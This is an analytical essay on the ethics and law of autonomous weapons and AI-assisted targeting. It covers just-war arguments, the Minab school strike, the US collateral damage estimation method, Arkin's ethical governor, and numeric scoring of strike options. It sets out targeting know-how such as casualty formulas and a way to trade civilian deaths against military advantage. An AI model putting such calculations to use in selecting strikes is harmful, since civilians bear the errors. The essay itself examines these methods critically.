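1. A person becomes liable to be killed only by being morally responsible for a wrongful threat to others.
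2. Soldiers who defend their country against an unjust invasion, by permissible means, pose no wrongful threat.
3. The invaders therefore wrong these soldiers by killing them, even if they follow every rule on the conduct of hostilities.

McMahan compares the invader to a bank robber. When a guard draws a gun to stop the robbery, the robber's life is in danger, but he does not gain a right to shoot the guard in self-defence.

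If the commander belongs to the invading army, on this view every option for destroying the workshop is wrong, even the attack on the lorry, which would probably kill no civilians. The soldiers who assemble the drones are resisting an invasion and have done nothing to lose their right to life. If she is defending her country, the soldiers in the workshop may be liable to be killed, but not necessarily equally. A conscript whose government lied to him about the war is less responsible than the officer who planned it.

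One objection to McMahan's view is that ordinary soldiers can't tell whether their war is just. In Shakespeare's *Henry V*, a soldier says that if the king's cause is wrong, obedience to the king wipes out the crime. McMahan can reply that ignorance and obedience are at best excuses, which reduce the blame for a wrongful killing without making it right. A lorry driver who couldn't have known that his brakes were faulty has still run somebody over. The reply works, but it doesn't help a soldier who has to decide what to do. McMahan doesn't propose making his view part of the law of war, largely because both sides usually believe their cause is just, and each would claim the extra permission his view gives the just side.

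If McMahan is right, the most important moral judgement about an attack is whether the war it belongs to is just. An aggressor's attacks would be impermissible even if the soldier or machine making them always respected distinction and proportionality. A soldier can at least refuse to fight in a war he believes to be unjust, although few do and armies punish refusal.

### The man in the bath and the girl with the goats

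Soldiers have also chosen not to shoot enemies whom the law allowed them to kill. Walzer collects several stories of what he calls the "naked soldier". The poet Robert Graves, an officer and sniper on the Western Front, saw a German bathing behind the lines. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who shot the German. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, did not fire at a man who was running along a trench holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell had come to Spain to shoot fascists, but a man in that position seemed to him a fellow creature.

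Both men were lawful targets. A soldier doesn't gain legal protection by bathing, just as he doesn't by sleeping. It also isn't clear that Graves's sergeant did anything worse than other soldiers do in war. The bather would have dressed, gone back to his trench, and perhaps killed somebody the next day. Orwell's restraint looks like mercy, which we may admire without thinking he owed it to the other man.

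In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre describes an incident from 2004, when he was a US Army Ranger in Afghanistan. He was with a small team hidden above a village when a girl of five or six with two goats walked a long loop around them, glancing over often. The soldiers heard chirping and thought she was whistling to the goats, but later realised the sound came from a radio. She was reporting their position, and fighters arrived soon afterwards. Scharre notes that the law of war sets no minimum age for taking part in hostilities, so she had made herself a lawful target by scouting for the enemy. Yet when the team discussed what they should have done differently, nobody suggested shooting her.

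Killing the girl would have been wrong, and most people will feel surer of that than of any theory that explains it. She could not have understood what she was doing, and adults had sent her, so in McMahan's terms she bore no moral responsibility for the threat. Attacking her would have been lawful, but she was owed restraint, whereas Orwell perhaps did not owe it to the man he spared.

This matters for machines because a weapon that applied the law on direct participation accurately would fire on the girl. An engineer could add an instruction never to fire on small children. Whether enough of these moral judgements can be put into rules is a separate problem. Mercy towards the man holding up his trousers is harder to specify in advance, because it depended on Orwell noticing something that no one had told him to look for. In *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, evidence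 to a British parliamentary committee, Enemark describes the risk as a loss of moral opportunity. When people take fewer of the decisions, they have fewer occasions to show compassion to an enemy whom the rules allow them to kill.

How much is lost depends on how often soldiers use such opportunities. These stories became famous partly because they are unusual, and the independence from orders that allows a soldier to spare a bather also makes it possible to murder a prisoner. Someone who wants machines in order to prevent such murders can admit that acts of mercy would be lost too. But the loss is real even if it is small, and a count of unlawful killings would not include it, because shooting the bather would have been lawful.

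### Killing a person for a reason

Many of the moral arguments against autonomous weapons owe something to "War and Massacre", an essay the philosopher Thomas Nagel published in 1972, during the Vietnam War. Nagel wanted to explain why it is wrong to massacre civilians even if it would end a war sooner and save lives overall. He thought that counting lives could never fully explain this, so he started from how one person may treat another in any quarrel.

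Nagel argues that hostility, including killing in war, must be aimed at a person as a subject, and at whatever about him makes it appropriate. If a taxi driver overcharges you, for example, you may argue with him about the fare, but you may not mock his accent or let down his tyres, even if that would get your money back, because your complaint is about the fare. In war, an enemy soldier's part in the fighting can make it appropriate to attack him, but nothing about a baker in the enemy's capital does. Bombing bakers to make their government surrender uses their deaths to put pressure on someone else, so on this view it is wrong even if it works.

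This gives a moral basis for the rule of distinction. If hostility must be a response to something about the target, then presumably somebody carrying out the attack has to be responding to it.

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser turned that suggestion into an argument against autonomous weapons in 2015. Put as premises and a conclusion, it runs roughly as follows:

1. There is something morally wrong with killing a person in war unless whoever decides to kill him does so for the right reasons, such as that he is a combatant and that the attack serves a just aim.
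2. Acting for a reason requires something like beliefs and desires, or the ability to take a fact as counting in favour of an action.
3. Machines of the kind that armies could build in the foreseeable future have no such states.
4. An autonomous weapon decides whom to kill.
5. There is therefore something morally wrong with using an autonomous weapon to kill people, even if it picks the same targets as a good soldier would.

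Purves, Jenkins and Strawser use two imaginary soldiers to support the claim that decisions to kill should be made for the right reasons. One is a racist who enlists because he wants to kill members of a group he hates, but he obeys every order and kills only lawful targets. The other is a sociopath who is just as obedient but isn't moved by moral reasons. Most people would be uneasy about sending either of them to war, although neither kills anyone whom a better soldier would have spared. If that unease is justified, reasons matter apart from results, and the machine resembles the sociopath. The philosophers think there is a strong reason against using autonomous weapons, but that a large enough moral advantage could outweigh it.

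The unease may instead arise because we expect the racist to shoot a prisoner one day when nobody is looking. It is hard to imagine him always obeying the rules, and perhaps our reaction doesn't adjust when the story tells us that he does. A well-tested machine would not have his temptations. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins add in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that the argument "cuts both ways". A machine that can't act for the right reasons can't act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers killed from hatred, concern about reasons would favour replacing them with machines. How people behave in combat therefore matters even to this argument, which was supposed to work whatever the results.

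Artillery shells do not act for reasons either, and few people think this counts against them. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser can answer that the gunner, not the shell, chooses where it lands, and the gunner has reasons. But this answer has an odd consequence for landmines. An ordinary mine kills whoever steps on it. Suppose an improved mine had a sensor that could tell soldiers from children, and it stayed inert when a child stepped on it. By the argument above, the improved mine is open to an objection that the ordinary one escapes, since only the improved mine chooses whom to kill. They accept this consequence and say that the lives the improved mine spares can outweigh the objection. Most people would surely see no objection to the improvement at all. That makes the comparison with the sociopath less convincing, because giving a weapon more discernment does not seem to make it morally worse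 in any respect.

The most plausible reply is that the commander's reasons are enough. She switches the weapon on to stop enemy tanks advancing through an empty valley, and its sensors pick out one tank and not another. Her reason for killing the crews applies to every tank in the valley, so it hardly matters that she doesn't know which crew will die. Her reasons cover less of the decision when she leaves more to the weapon, for example by releasing it over a town for a week with instructions to attack anything that looks like a fighter. She has a reason for wanting fighters dead, but she has not considered whether the man on the corner is a fighter, or whether to kill him in front of his neighbours.

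Putting a person at the controls does not guarantee that anyone acts for good reasons. Asaro's button-presser, who gets a stream of targets and no time to check them, has hardly more reason to kill any particular person than the software does. *Crimes of Dispassion*, an essay on autonomous weapons and systematic killing, cites the philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote about the atomic age. Anders feared that people could be used "like screws in a machine" in actions whose effects they could not imagine and would not approve of if they could. If killing must be done for reasons, then a decision-support system that hurries people into approving targets is open to much the same objection as a weapon that fires by itself.

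### Respect for the enemy

Sparrow's argument is also based on Nagel, but it concerns the relationship between the people on either side of the weapon. He begins by conceding a good deal to the defenders of autonomous weapons. Machines may be able to identify targets reliably under water, in the air or in tank battles, where few civilians are about, though recognising surrender would remain hard. Whatever is wrong with such a machine must then be something other than its mistakes. In the version that treats the machine itself as the killer, his argument is:

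1. Killing an enemy is compatible with respect for his humanity only if it takes place within a relationship between persons, in which the killer acknowledges the features that make him a legitimate target.
2. When an autonomous weapon decides to attack, no person decides whether the target should live or die.
3. The relationship is therefore missing, and the killing is disrespectful however accurate the weapon is.

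Sparrow sees the weakness of this version. Unless the machine is a moral agent, it seems more natural to call it a tool that an officer uses to kill people. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away probably doesn't know who is there, and a mine kills whoever triggers it. If Nagel's relationship can hold between the people who use these weapons and the people they kill, it's hard to see why it couldn't hold between an officer and the people killed by a machine she launched. As Sparrow observes, the comparison could also lead someone to think worse of missiles and mines, but the law of war has not rejected every weapon that kills strangers from far away.

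Sparrow finds a tension in how people defend autonomous weapons. The more advocates praise a machine's ability to make complex decisions without help, the less convincing it is to call the machine a mere tool that carries out an officer's intention. This is a fair point against some of the advertising, but a company's description of its product doesn't determine whether the product is an agent. Sparrow has also argued that such a machine may leave nobody responsible for the deaths it causes.

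Sparrow therefore offers a second version of the argument, which accepts that the machine is a tool. What counts as respect depends partly on convention, as Nagel acknowledged. Mutilating an enemy's corpse is a war crime because it expresses contempt, even though it causes him no pain, and societies differ over which treatment of the dead expresses contempt. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to letting robots kill people. He interprets this hostility as reflecting a widely shared belief that sending a robot to kill someone treats him like vermin. If respect requires us to avoid what people widely understand as contempt, armies should not use autonomous weapons against people, and states have grounds for a treaty banning them.

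Some defenders of the weapons answer that a Hellfire missile kills in the same way whether it comes from a crewed helicopter, a remotely piloted drone or a robot. Sparrow replies that the officer who sends out the robot has launched a robot rather than a missile, so if we treat the robot as her means of killing, we must judge the robot. That seems right, but it shows only that the robot could be a disrespectful means of killing. Sparrow still needs the convention to show that it is one.

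Skerker and colleagues doubt that autonomous weapons are evil in themselves. They argue that poison gas, starvation and napalm are, because they are cruel and cause gratuitous suffering, but that an autonomous weapon need not be cruel. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to Sparrow's article of the same name, calls the distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones "illusory". It adds that if a machine would kill fewer civilians than soldiers would, sending the machine is consistent with an ordinary understanding of respect.

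The survey is also weak support for a moral claim. People may oppose killer robots because they expect them to malfunction, or because of films they have seen. If the machines became familiar and people stopped objecting, Sparrow's second version would no longer apply to them. He accepts that this makes the case weaker than critics of the weapons would like, but thinks it is strong enough to justify a ban.

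Skerker and colleagues still see some merit in Sparrow's view, and offer their own explanation, which they call the martial contract. Under this contract, soldiers give up their right not to be attacked, but only to agents who can understand what a human life is worth. An officer can't transfer the privilege of attacking them to a machine, which is incapable of holding it, so letting a machine choose which soldiers to kill breaks the agreement and disrespects them. Skerker and colleagues know that the contract depends on a controversial idea, the moral equality of combatants, so they offer it mainly to explain why many people find the weapons grotesque. Like Sparrow's argument, it has difficulty with machines that are tools. If the machine only carries out the officer's attack, she has not transferred any privilege to it. And because the contract is between soldiers, it can't explain what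 would be wrong with a machine putting civilians at risk.

### Dignity

Diplomats and campaigners more often talk about dignity. Asaro based his 2012 argument on the human rights to life and due process. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, discussed the subject in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council and in later articles. The ICRC published a report on the ethics of autonomous weapons in 2018. Their arguments overlap but depend on different premises.

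| Version | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Asaro | People have rights to life and due process. These rights can be overridden only under limited conditions, and a person must judge whether the conditions hold. | Nobody may let a machine start using lethal force unless a person has judged that use of force legitimate. |
| Heyns | It violates dignity to treat a person as an object. A machine handles its target as data, and the target can't appeal to its humanity. | Machines should not have the power of life and death over people. |
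| ICRC | It matters how people come to be killed, including who decides. Without human agency in that decision, the dignity of those at risk suffers. | People must keep enough control to connect their own intentions with what the weapon does. |

Amoroso and Tamburrini argue in *Filling the Empty Box* that autonomous weapons rule out in advance any chance for the people facing them to appeal to the shared humanity of someone on the other side. That chance matters at a checkpoint or in a house search, where a frightened man can raise his hands and shout that his children are inside. The argument has very little bearing on air war, because the families above the workshop can't appeal to a pilot at 8,000 metres, however kind the pilot is.

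Heyns's claim about data has the same problem. An analyst who approves a strike from telephone records and a blurred video also treats the target as a collection of data, and so does an artillery officer working from a grid reference. Perhaps that is a reason to object to much of modern warfare, but it is not a reason to object to machines in particular.

The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher argued in 2016 that people use the word "dignity" too freely in this debate. In his view, people killed by an autonomous weapon lose no more dignity than people killed by a crewed aircraft. The robot ethicist Amanda Sharkey concluded in 2019 that autonomous weapons do conflict with dignity in several of its senses, but that other weapons and technologies do too. The word has so many meanings that she advises critics not to rely on it alone. These objections affect Asaro's version least, because it requires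 a person to judge each use of force and needs no theory of dignity. Its weak point is the claim that someone must judge *each* use, since the general decision to stop the tanks in the valley also seems to be a judgement that killing their crews is legitimate.

Scharre doubts that death by machine is any worse for the person who dies. *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons and Decision Support*, an article on the site The Strategy Bridge, accepts that a robot doesn't give its victims a more horrible death but considers this beside the point, because its objection rests on Immanuel Kant's idea that moral agents owe each other respect. We recognise such duties in court, where a defendant is owed a trial even if a coin toss would convict no more innocent people. But a trial also gives the defendant a chance to go free, and he'd have less reason to value it if it made a wrongful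 conviction more likely. Similarly, a mother in the flats would probably give up any amount of respectful deliberation for a slightly better chance that her son survives.

### Ten deaths or fifteen

Suppose an army has to drive enemy fighters out of a district where 1,000 civilians live. The staff expect 15 civilians to die if soldiers choose the targets and 10 if an autonomous weapon does. Either way, the army would take the district and lose the same number of its own soldiers. Using the autonomous weapon would lower the residents' average risk of dying from 1.5 per cent to 1 per cent.

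In this case, no objection based on the machine's mistakes applies unless someone doubts the estimates. Skerker and colleagues define a deontological objection to these weapons as one that would still count against them even if they gave the best results. The arguments from reasons, respect and dignity are all meant to be objections of this kind. If they are sound, they must count to some degree against using the machine here.

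Sparrow thinks it is wrong to judge the weapons only by their outcomes, a standard by which the army should use the machine. A soldier who deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't defend himself by pointing out that other soldiers typically kill three. The standard for protecting civilians from such killings is arguably perfection. We can reasonably expect people to meet it because they always could, even if they seldom do, but we can't reasonably expect it of a machine that works by statistics.

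Whether this helps depends on how the civilians die. If the deaths are foreseen side effects of lawful attacks, nobody has killed anyone deliberately or negligently, and Sparrow's standard doesn't apply. The duty to choose the means that causes least civilian harm, which is part of the law as well as of Walzer's ethics, then seems to favour the machine. If the deaths come from carelessness and bad temper, the soldiers who cause them are blameworthy by his standard. But the commander has to choose a method before the attack, rather than excuse a killing she has already committed, and she knows that some of her soldiers will fall short. The fact that they could have behaved better would not help the five extra victims.

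Suppose all the residents said they preferred the machine. Sparrow discusses a similar argument by Brian Williams, who claimed that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to Pakistani army operations because the army was so much more destructive. Sparrow replies that such consent is close to coerced, because the attacker has in effect told people to choose how it will endanger them. He is right that their preference can't justify attacking the district, but it can be a good reason to choose one method over another if the army is going to attack anyway. Similarly, a kidnapper should loosen a hostage's rope when asked, even though the hostage hasn't consented to the kidnapping.

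An absolute opponent of the machine must accept five more civilian deaths so that a person decides on each killing, including the killing of enemy fighters. In *The ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2017) give arguments from duties and rights priority over arguments from consequences. On that basis they would prohibit autonomy in lethal weapons, while allowing it in some systems that defend against incoming weapons. The position is coherent, and Nagel likewise held that one must not massacre civilians even to save a larger number. But a massacre wrongs the people who are massacred, and most of them would object to it. Here the civilians at risk have good reason to want the machine, so it is harder to say on whose behalf the opponent refuses it. He could answer that he speaks for the enemy fighters, but he would then have to justify the five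 deaths to the civilians' families on the ground that a human decision shows the fighters more respect.

Moderate opponents such as Purves, Jenkins and Strawser can keep the objection and still allow the machine in this case, because saving five lives out of fifteen is a large moral advantage. This position is more believable, but moderates who take it can no longer claim a general prohibition, at least on these grounds. They also need to say roughly how large the advantage must be. If soldiers would kill 11 people and the machine 10, would the objection still rule out the machine? I expect different moderates would answer differently, and the argument from reasons includes no way to compare a missing reason with a life.

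If only the number of deaths matters, people who favour the machine have no grounds to object to an army of obedient sociopaths with the same record. They must also consider what the number of deaths leaves out. The machine might kill the man in the bath, and would kill the girl with the goats if nobody had thought to forbid it. Enemark also points out that they judge the machine against how badly people behave. If soldiers grew more careless and killed 30 civilians instead of 15, a machine that killed 25 would count as an improvement.

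The comparison also assumes that the army fights equally often with either method. Enemark and Sparrow both worry that machines could make political violence more likely, Enemark because attack and defence could become too fast for humans to understand, and Sparrow because governments find it easier to go to war when none of their own soldiers will die. The machine kills a third fewer civilians per operation, so 50% more operations would cancel the saving. No one knows whether that would happen, but a commander choosing a weapon for one district will not notice this kind of effect, because she sees only the 10 and the 15 civilian deaths per operation.

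She should also ask why the machine does better. If the reason is that its sensors can distinguish a rifle from an umbrella, she could give the soldiers the same sensors and let them decide. If the soldiers then also killed only 10, she could save the five lives and keep a person's judgement. She has to decide which matters more only if the advantage comes from removing the person, for example because the soldiers are frightened, are too slow, or overrule the machine when it is right.

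## Which parts of the legal weighing can be computed?

The commander who faced the drone workshop took two figures for each option as given, the chance of success and the expected number of civilian deaths. Software can help produce such figures. Her staff must recognise the objects in a drone's video, judge whether the people and buildings in it are lawful targets, estimate the harm to civilians and the military advantage, and compare the two. Computers already do much of the work of recognising objects and estimating harm. They are less useful for judging whether a target is lawful or how much its destruction would help. They can compare harm with advantage only after someone has supplied a number that the law does not provide.

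### Recognising objects

Targets are easiest to recognise when speed and direction are enough to identify them. Israel's Iron Dome detects incoming rockets by radar. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, explains that the system relies on details such as an object's direction and speed to decide whether it is a target. Military lorries are harder to recognise than rockets because many civilian objects look like them, especially from above and under a tarpaulin, while few civilian objects fly like a rocket.

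The American armed forces use Palantir's Maven Smart System for this harder work. It combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, and marks possible targets. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Military Times, 2026) reports that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, according to Defense Department data. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets, because they are camouflaged.

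These rough figures mean little without knowing what the objects were and what the weather was like, and newer software may do better. Matviyuk's explanation matters more than his number. An incoming rocket is hard to disguise, whereas soldiers on the ground have good reason to learn what fools the software.

Even a much better recogniser would raise many false alarms when targets are rare. Suppose 1,000 lorries use a road in a week and five of them carry drone parts. The software flags 90 per cent of the five and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. On average it flags 4.5 military lorries and about 10 civilian ones, so more than two thirds of the flagged lorries are civilian. Staff can set the software to flag only the most likely cases, but then it will miss more of the military lorries. The right setting depends on how sure an attacker must be, and the treaty gives no figure for that.

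### Judging status and conduct

Software that recognised every object in a scene perfectly would still report only, for example, a lorry, two men and some boxes, but whether anyone may attack them depends on what is in the boxes and what the men are doing.

Some military conduct leaves a physical trace. Radar can track an artillery shell back to the gun that fired it, and whoever is operating the gun is taking part in the fighting. Megan Ezekannagha, a lawyer quoted in the Strauss Center's *AI and U.S. Army Counterfire Under the Law of War* (2026), argues that AI can help an army validate targets better when it fires back at enemy artillery, and that it does not change what the law requires. This is plausible for the gun itself, but the shell's path doesn't show whether civilians live next to the gun.

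A man with a rifle is harder to judge. He may be a fighter, a policeman or a farmer guarding sheep, and if he is a fighter, attacking him becomes unlawful as soon as he throws the rifle down to surrender. To tell these cases apart, a system would have to interpret gestures and local customs, often from blurry, low-resolution images. No army appears to have published a test in which software did this reliably.

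Buildings can be just as difficult. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials say at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12. The site had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. American databases still listed it as military years after it had gained walls, separate entrances and a playground, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's account of an unpublished Pentagon investigation. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, recorded them in a tool that had no link to the official target database.

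The available reporting doesn't establish that software chose to attack the school. The record Maven used was wrong. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports that American staff apparently expected Maven to spot stale or inconsistent intelligence, while Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. Better image recognition would have helped only if somebody had run it on recent pictures and connected the result to the target record.

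Part of that work can be computed. The school had its own website, and software could compare every entry on a target list with public maps and send any mismatch to an analyst. This check is inexpensive, and armies should run it. It wouldn't reveal that soldiers had moved out of a workshop last week, or that a clinic had opened yesterday in somebody's front room. Someone would also still have to find out which of two conflicting records was true.

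### Estimating harm to civilians

The American armed forces call their method collateral damage estimation (CDE). The fullest public account is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). Later editions have replaced it, but the Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) still lists the same five levels.

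| Level | What the analyst does |
|---|---|
| 1. Initial analysis | Confirms that someone has identified the target, then looks for civilian objects within a radius wide enough for almost any non-nuclear weapon |
| 2. General analysis | Repeats the search with the radius for precision-guided weapons |
| 3. Weaponeering analysis | Repeats it for the particular weapon and way of delivering it |
| 4. Refined analysis | Assumes a fuze that sets the warhead off underground or inside the target, and considers how solid the nearby buildings are |
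| 5. Casualty analysis | Estimates how many civilians the attack would kill or injure |

At each of the first four levels, the estimate is "low" if no civilian object lies within the radius, and the analyst can usually stop there. Otherwise the analyst moves to the next level, where tighter restrictions on the weapon shrink the radius. A "low" estimate can still leave some risk to civilians. In the first three levels, the radius is the distance at which an unprotected person standing in the open has less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound.

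If the staff treat the whole block of flats as the target, it serves both military and civilian purposes, so the analyst has to go on to Level 5. The casualty estimate there is a multiplication:

casualties = floor area in thousands of square feet × share of the building affected × people per thousand square feet × casualty factor

The casualty factor is either 1.0 or 0.25. Analysts use 1.0 for a target with mixed uses, and 0.25 for people inside a neighbouring building that only the outer part of the radius reaches. Suppose the flats fill four floors of 70 feet by 50, or 14,000 square feet. The large bomb affects all of it, and the reference table for the region gives one person per thousand square feet at that hour. The estimate is 14 × 1 × 1 × 1.0 = 14. If the small munition affects half the building, and firing it when most residents are out lowers the density to 0.43, the estimate is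 3. (Some casualties would survive, but the example counts them all as deaths.)

This is simple enough to do by hand. Students at the Joint Targeting School can take the practical exam with a calculator, in which case they get 105 minutes instead of 90. Their lesson on automated tools comes after the exam.

The inputs are much less reliable than the arithmetic. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told Defense Daily that his team used old census figures. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that casualty analysis is "not an exact science" and that nobody should present the result as a precise count. They require analysts who have no imagery less than 90 days old to tell the commander about the added risk. The imagery behind the Minab strike was seven years old, according to a New York Times report that The Decoder cites.

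The method also leaves out several ways civilians die. It assumes that weapons work as designed. It doesn't count people driving or walking past, so the lorry outside town might score zero instead of 0.2. And it ignores secondary explosions, which is a serious omission for a workshop full of drones and their warheads. In March 2017, an American aircraft dropped a 500-pound-class bomb on two snipers in a building in Mosul. The general who approved the strike did not know that civilians were inside. The bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted in the building, and more than 100 civilians died.

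An even larger omission is misidentification of the target. It causes most incidents of collateral damage, according to feedback from operations cited in a footnote to the 2015 instruction. If the record describes a school as a naval facility, an analyst can follow every step correctly and still not count the children there.

The accuracy of the estimates is hard to determine. Larry Lewis, who co-wrote a study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, told Defense Daily that predicted and actual harm differ and that the Pentagon needs statistics to calibrate its tools. Garlasco said that nobody checks the predictions against actual deaths. The Pentagon replied that isolating the effect of one tool is generally not practical, because many other things influence civilian casualties. That is a reason not to credit or blame the software for a campaign's total, but it is still possible to compare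 a forecast of 14 deaths with the number of people killed. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) attributes 153 civilian deaths in 2025 to three air strikes in Yemen. The units involved visited none of the sites and interviewed no witnesses, because the area was contested, and the entries for the three strikes include no earlier estimate to compare with the death toll.

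### Why a casualty threshold is not a judgement of proportionality

Under the 2015 instruction, the analyst compared the casualty estimate with the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, which political leaders or senior commanders set in advance. If the estimate was higher, the target became "CDE 5-High" and the decision went to a more senior officer, unless that officer had already delegated it. Some decisions could go as far as the defence secretary or the president.

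Defense Daily reports that the cut-off value was 30 during the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration. Peter Gersten, a retired air force officer who helped run the campaign against Islamic State, said that an attack on Osama bin Laden would have had a value of 30, while one on a low-level commander would typically have had zero. The Pentagon dropped the cut-off values in 2018, and a spokesman said it had found them neither effective nor useful.

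Suppose the cut-off for the workshop were five estimated deaths. The commander could approve the small munition or the attack on the lorry herself, but would have to refer the large bomb to a superior. The cut-off would not settle whether an attack was proportionate. Depending on what the drones do, three estimated deaths could be excessive, or 14 could be acceptable.

The casualty estimate covers only the harm. People who set a higher cut-off for bin Laden than for a junior commander also consider the advantage, but they do so for a whole class of targets, without knowing what a particular attack would achieve. The Joint Chiefs of Staff therefore require the commander to judge separately whether the harm is excessive. France's joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), likewise describes the estimate as a tool that helps the decision-maker weigh the risk against the expected advantage.

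### Estimating the military advantage

Engineers can test how often a munition penetrates a concrete wall, so the 80 per cent chance of destroying the workshop could rest on good evidence. But the military advantage of destroying it also depends on how the enemy responds. Suppose the workshop makes 40 drones a week, and one soldier dies on average for every 60 drones. If the enemy needs three weeks to reopen elsewhere, the strike prevents 120 drones and saves two soldiers. If reopening takes one week, the strike saves two thirds of a soldier on average. A mistake about the reopening time alone can therefore change the estimated advantage threefold. If the garrison is going to withdraw on Friday, the advantage may nearly vanish, and only people who know the plan can take that into account.

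According to Military Times, Maven uses a language model, Anthropic's Claude, to rank targets by strategic importance. The law requires more than a ranking, which can place the workshop above a fuel depot without showing whether either is worth one civilian life.

It would also be hard to train software to do better. A program can learn to recognise lorries from pictures that people have labelled, but nobody can reliably label past strikes with the military advantage they brought. That would require knowing how the fighting would have gone without them, and historians still disagree about what whole bombing campaigns achieved. Software can usefully add up production figures and model supply routes, but its estimate of the advantage is no more reliable than the assumptions about the enemy behind it.

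### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, the roboticist who hopes that machines could follow the law better than soldiers do, tried to automate the whole sequence. In 2009 he and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology, with money from the US Army, described a prototype they called an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out. It works like this:

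1. Programmers write the rules as logical statements. Some are prohibitions from the law of war, such as a ban on attacking a target close to a cultural landmark. Others come from the rules of engagement and include obligations, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged".
2. The robot's sensors classify a possible target and attach a degree of certainty. If that is below a threshold that people set before the mission, the robot may not fire.
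3. The governor turns the sensor data into statements, such as that the target is inside the permitted area, and compares them with the prohibitions. If the attack would break any of them, the governor suppresses it.
4. If no prohibition applies, the governor looks for an obligation. Without one, it suppresses the attack too, so the robot fires only when its orders require it to.
5. If the attack passes, the proportionality routine starts with the most effective weapon and searches for the release position that causes the least "carnage", a total of casualties and structural damage.
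6. The governor looks up whether that much harm is acceptable for a target of this importance. If it isn't, the routine tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes, the robot doesn't fire.

When the governor suppresses an attack, it reports which constraint was responsible, so that a person or the planning software can look for an alternative.

In the last step's table, the target's importance ranges from 1 to 5 and the civilian harm from none to high. For example, a target of importance 2 justifies low harm, and only a target of importance 5 justifies high harm. Arkin's team invented these values for the demonstration.

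The demonstrations were simulations of a drone armed with missiles and 500-pound bombs. In one, the governor suppressed an attack on enemy soldiers gathered for a funeral because the cemetery they were in counted as a cultural landmark. In the other, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a stationary taxi. The governor rejected bomb releases that would damage the hospital or the flats and found one that would spare both, though it might kill the people in the taxi.

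The demonstrations showed that a computer can apply written prohibitions consistently once it has the right description of the scene. They did not test whether a robot could produce that description. Arkin and his colleagues acknowledged that accurate discrimination between targets was a major assumption of their research. Arkin later told the science writer Paul Hyman that he had received little or no feedback from the Pentagon and didn't know whether it would use the design.

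The computer scientist Noel Sharkey, one of Asaro's fellow campaigners, thinks the assumption about discrimination leaves out most of the difficulty. He has argued that robots lack sensors that can reliably separate civilians from combatants, and that the law offers no definition of a civilian that a programmer could code. Soldiers rely on common sense and an understanding of other people's intentions. Sharkey calls choosing the weapon and aim that cause the least harm the "easy" proportionality problem. The "hard" one is deciding whether the remaining harm is excessive, and he sees no metric for that.

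Recognition software has improved a great deal since 2009, which weakens Sharkey's point about sensors but not his point about proportionality. Arkin's search over weapons and release positions addresses the easy problem, but his table for the hard problem only contains answers that a person entered.

Another fault is that the routine stops at the first weapon whose harm is acceptable. If the table allowed 14 deaths for a target as important as the workshop, the governor would choose the large bomb and never consider the small munition, even though the law requires an attacker to consider it. The routine can also choose only among the weapons and positions it has been given. When Iraqi forces parked missile launchers beside mosques, the American general David Deptula had his aircraft loaded with cement bombs, an option that no search would have found unless someone had thought of it first.

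A programmer could easily make the routine compare every weapon. But the small munition is less likely to work, so the programmer would have to specify how many extra deaths a better chance of success is worth.

### Putting a number on the workshop

Call that missing value r, the number of civilian deaths that the commander treats destroying the workshop as worth. If r is 20, she would accept up to 20 deaths for its certain destruction. She can then score each option as its chance of success times r, minus the expected deaths:

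| r | A: large bomb (0.95r − 14) | B: small munition (0.8r − 3) | C: lorry (0.5r − 0.2) | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −9.25 | 1 | 2.3 | C |
| 20 | 5 | 13 | 9.8 | B |
| 100 | 81 | 77 | 49.8 | A |

C scores best if r is below about 9.3, B if r is between 9.3 and about 73.3, and A if r is higher. At 9.3, B's extra 30 percentage points of success over C are worth its extra 2.8 deaths. At 73.3, A's extra 15 percentage points over B are worth its extra 11 deaths. If r is below 0.4, every option has a negative score and it is better not to attack.

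A machine can do this calculation instantly, but no legal rule sets the value of r. That value depends on how much the destruction would help the attacker and how many deaths that much help is worth. Better military intelligence can improve the estimate of how much it would help, but can't establish how many deaths the help is worth, because that isn't a fact about the enemy or the building.

Some researchers choose a minimum ratio of military advantage to harm themselves. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) sets it at 15 in a formal test for cyber weapons, and notes that no court has adopted this figure. Applying such a ratio to the workshop would still require a value for r. The small munition's expected advantage would have to be worth at least 15 times its three deaths, or 45, so it would pass only if r were at least 56.

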